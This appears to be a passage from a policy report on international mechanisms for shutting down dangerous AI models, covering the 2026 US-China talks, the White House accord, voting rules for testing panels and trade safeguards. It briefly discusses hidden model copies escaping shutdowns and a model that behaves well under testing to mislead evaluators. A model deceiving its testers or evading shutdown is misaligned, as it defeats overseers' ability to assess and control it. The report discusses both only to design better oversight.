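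A group of states that could control the chip supply is already forming without China. In mid-November 2026, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US State Department programme. 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (roughly, "US signs 'AI supply chain protection' pact with allies to counter China"), names South Korea, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories and adds that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were due to sign a week later. The signatories plan to set up working groups and promise to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage if stolen.

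Those working groups could discuss shutdowns, and better protection against theft would close one route by which models escape them. The effect on hidden copies would still be small. In the earlier example, 40 hosts could each run one server, each with a 5% chance of doing so. If 13 of them joined a coalition and kept their word, the chance that at least one of the others ran the model would fall only from 87% to 75%. A coalition could do more against a mass service, which only five hosts could run. If four of them joined, the chance would fall from 23% to 5%. If the fifth were China, however, 5% would probably understate the chance, especially since the declaration is meant to counter Chinese influence.

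The most useful starting point for a leading model is therefore an agreement between the United States and China that makes each responsible for its own companies and agencies. After that, other states would matter, first for chips and then for finding small copies.

### What states had agreed by December 2026

The year's most prominent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was between the US government and companies. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire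 an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that any problems are fixed.

That committee could presumably decide to withdraw a dangerous model, but none of the four layers obliges it to. The accord creates no legal duties and refers vaguely to possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". It applies to companies, so it would not make the Pentagon give up a model, and no one outside the United States has signed it.

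Talks between the United States and China went further than many people expected, but they have not committed either country to stopping any AI system. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that officials proposed in September that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the Washington summit later that week ended without a formal AI agreement. Late on 25 September the White House nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

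*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the risk-notification channel between the two countries or what each side would have to disclose. Within a week, the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggested that the President had little interest in working further with China on AI safety. According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) (roughly, "Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China at Shenzhen APEC"), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing such a channel on 11 November as something he hoped to build with China, along with an exchange of standards for testing models. So the channel was probably not yet working.

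Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent described one of them in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said both leaders want humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. This guardrail restricts how an army uses a model but not which models it may run, so an army could comply and still keep a model that every other country had banned.

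Exchanging testing standards could do more to support a future shutdown than the rule on military decisions. Two governments that run the same tests are more likely to reach similar estimates of x, and they could start running them before agreeing on any penalty. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

No published agreement between the United States and China requires either country to withdraw a model because the other considers it dangerous. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes a little closer by requiring its parties to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but each party decides for itself, and activities that protect national security are exempt. The European Commission has the strongest existing shutdown power that covers several states, under the AI Act, but the Act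 also exempts those states' militaries.

### Deciding that a model is dangerous

If a single government can declare a model dangerous, it can act quickly, but other governments have little reason to accept its judgement. If every member of a coalition has to agree, any one of them can protect its own model. A panel that decides by majority partly avoids both problems.

Suppose three national testing institutes examine a model independently. Each has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of judging a safe one dangerous. In the last row of the table, one institute always votes to clear the model because its government has told it to.

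| Rule for a ban | Bans a dangerous model | Bans a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one institute votes for it | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three vote for it | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three vote for it | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three, one institute under orders to clear | 81% | 1% |

Majority voting still works fairly well when one member is biased against bans, whereas under unanimity that member could block every ban. A bias towards bans does more damage to innocent developers. If one institute always votes for a ban, majority rule would condemn 19% of safe models. Governments could therefore let any one institute suspend a model for a few days, and require a majority to extend the suspension.

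These figures hold only if the institutes' mistakes are independent. A model that had learned to behave well under testing could mislead all three, so the panel should also consider evidence from the model's use, such as records of an attack or testimony from the developer's staff.

The panel would also need a definition of danger, and national laws differ on how to write one. A law can ban conduct, such as using a model to break into a bank, or capability, which means banning a model because it could be used to break into one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found capability bans in only a handful of the places it compared. Conduct bans can build on existing law, but capability bans have no such precedent in domestic AI law. Most of the shutdowns that matter here would rest on capability, because governments would want to act before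 an attack.

The same comparison found that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only absolute bans, while other jurisdictions allow an activity subject to conditions. An agreement written in one form is hard to carry out in a country that uses the other. Negotiators could avoid some of this trouble by specifying the result, that nobody on a member's territory runs the model, and letting each country choose the legal form.

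### Keeping trade disputes out of shutdowns

Governments could use a safety ban to remove a foreign competitor, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such a ban from a genuine one. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He may be right about the attacks, but if the United States asked China to disable one of those models, a Chinese official would have reason to wonder whether the request was meant to stop attacks or to protect the American lead.

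World trade rules already deal with a similar problem in food. Members of the World Trade Organization may restrict imports to protect health, but they need scientific evidence and may not treat similar risks differently without good reason. If the evidence is incomplete, they can act provisionally but must then look for more. In 1998 the organisation ruled that the EU had not based its ban on hormone-treated beef on a proper assessment of the risks. The EU kept the ban and accepted retaliatory tariffs, and its fear of hormones may have been sincere.

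Equal treatment would be the most useful of these rules for AI. A state that asked others to disable a model because of its hacking ability would have to run the same test on its own companies' models and stop any that exceeded the same threshold. In Anthropic's tests after the June suspension, every other model it tried could reproduce the exploit that had worried officials. Under an equal-treatment rule, Washington would have had to restrict the American models among them or drop the case against Fable 5.

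Compensation could discourage groundless requests, but setting the amount is difficult. Suppose a ban on a foreign model shifts $100 million a month to the requesting state's companies. The model stays suspended for a month while the panel decides, and a ban that the panel upholds lasts a year in all. If the panel wrongly upholds 20% of groundless bans, such a request is worth $320 million on average:

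0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $1,200 million = $320 million

To make requesting a groundless ban unprofitable, the requesting state would have to pay more than $400 million after a rejection, which is four times what the foreign company lost during the suspension. About $135 million would be enough if the panel upheld only 2.8% of groundless bans, the same rate as the three institutes deciding by majority.

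A large payment would also deter states, particularly poor ones, from making honest requests. The panel could limit the payment to cases where the requesting state had withheld evidence or kept running the model itself. For honest mistakes, an automatic expiry date may be a better safeguard. If an emergency suspension ended after 14 days unless the panel renewed it, the developer would lose two weeks of business from a mistaken request, and a government that wanted a longer ban would have to produce its evidence before the 14 days ended.
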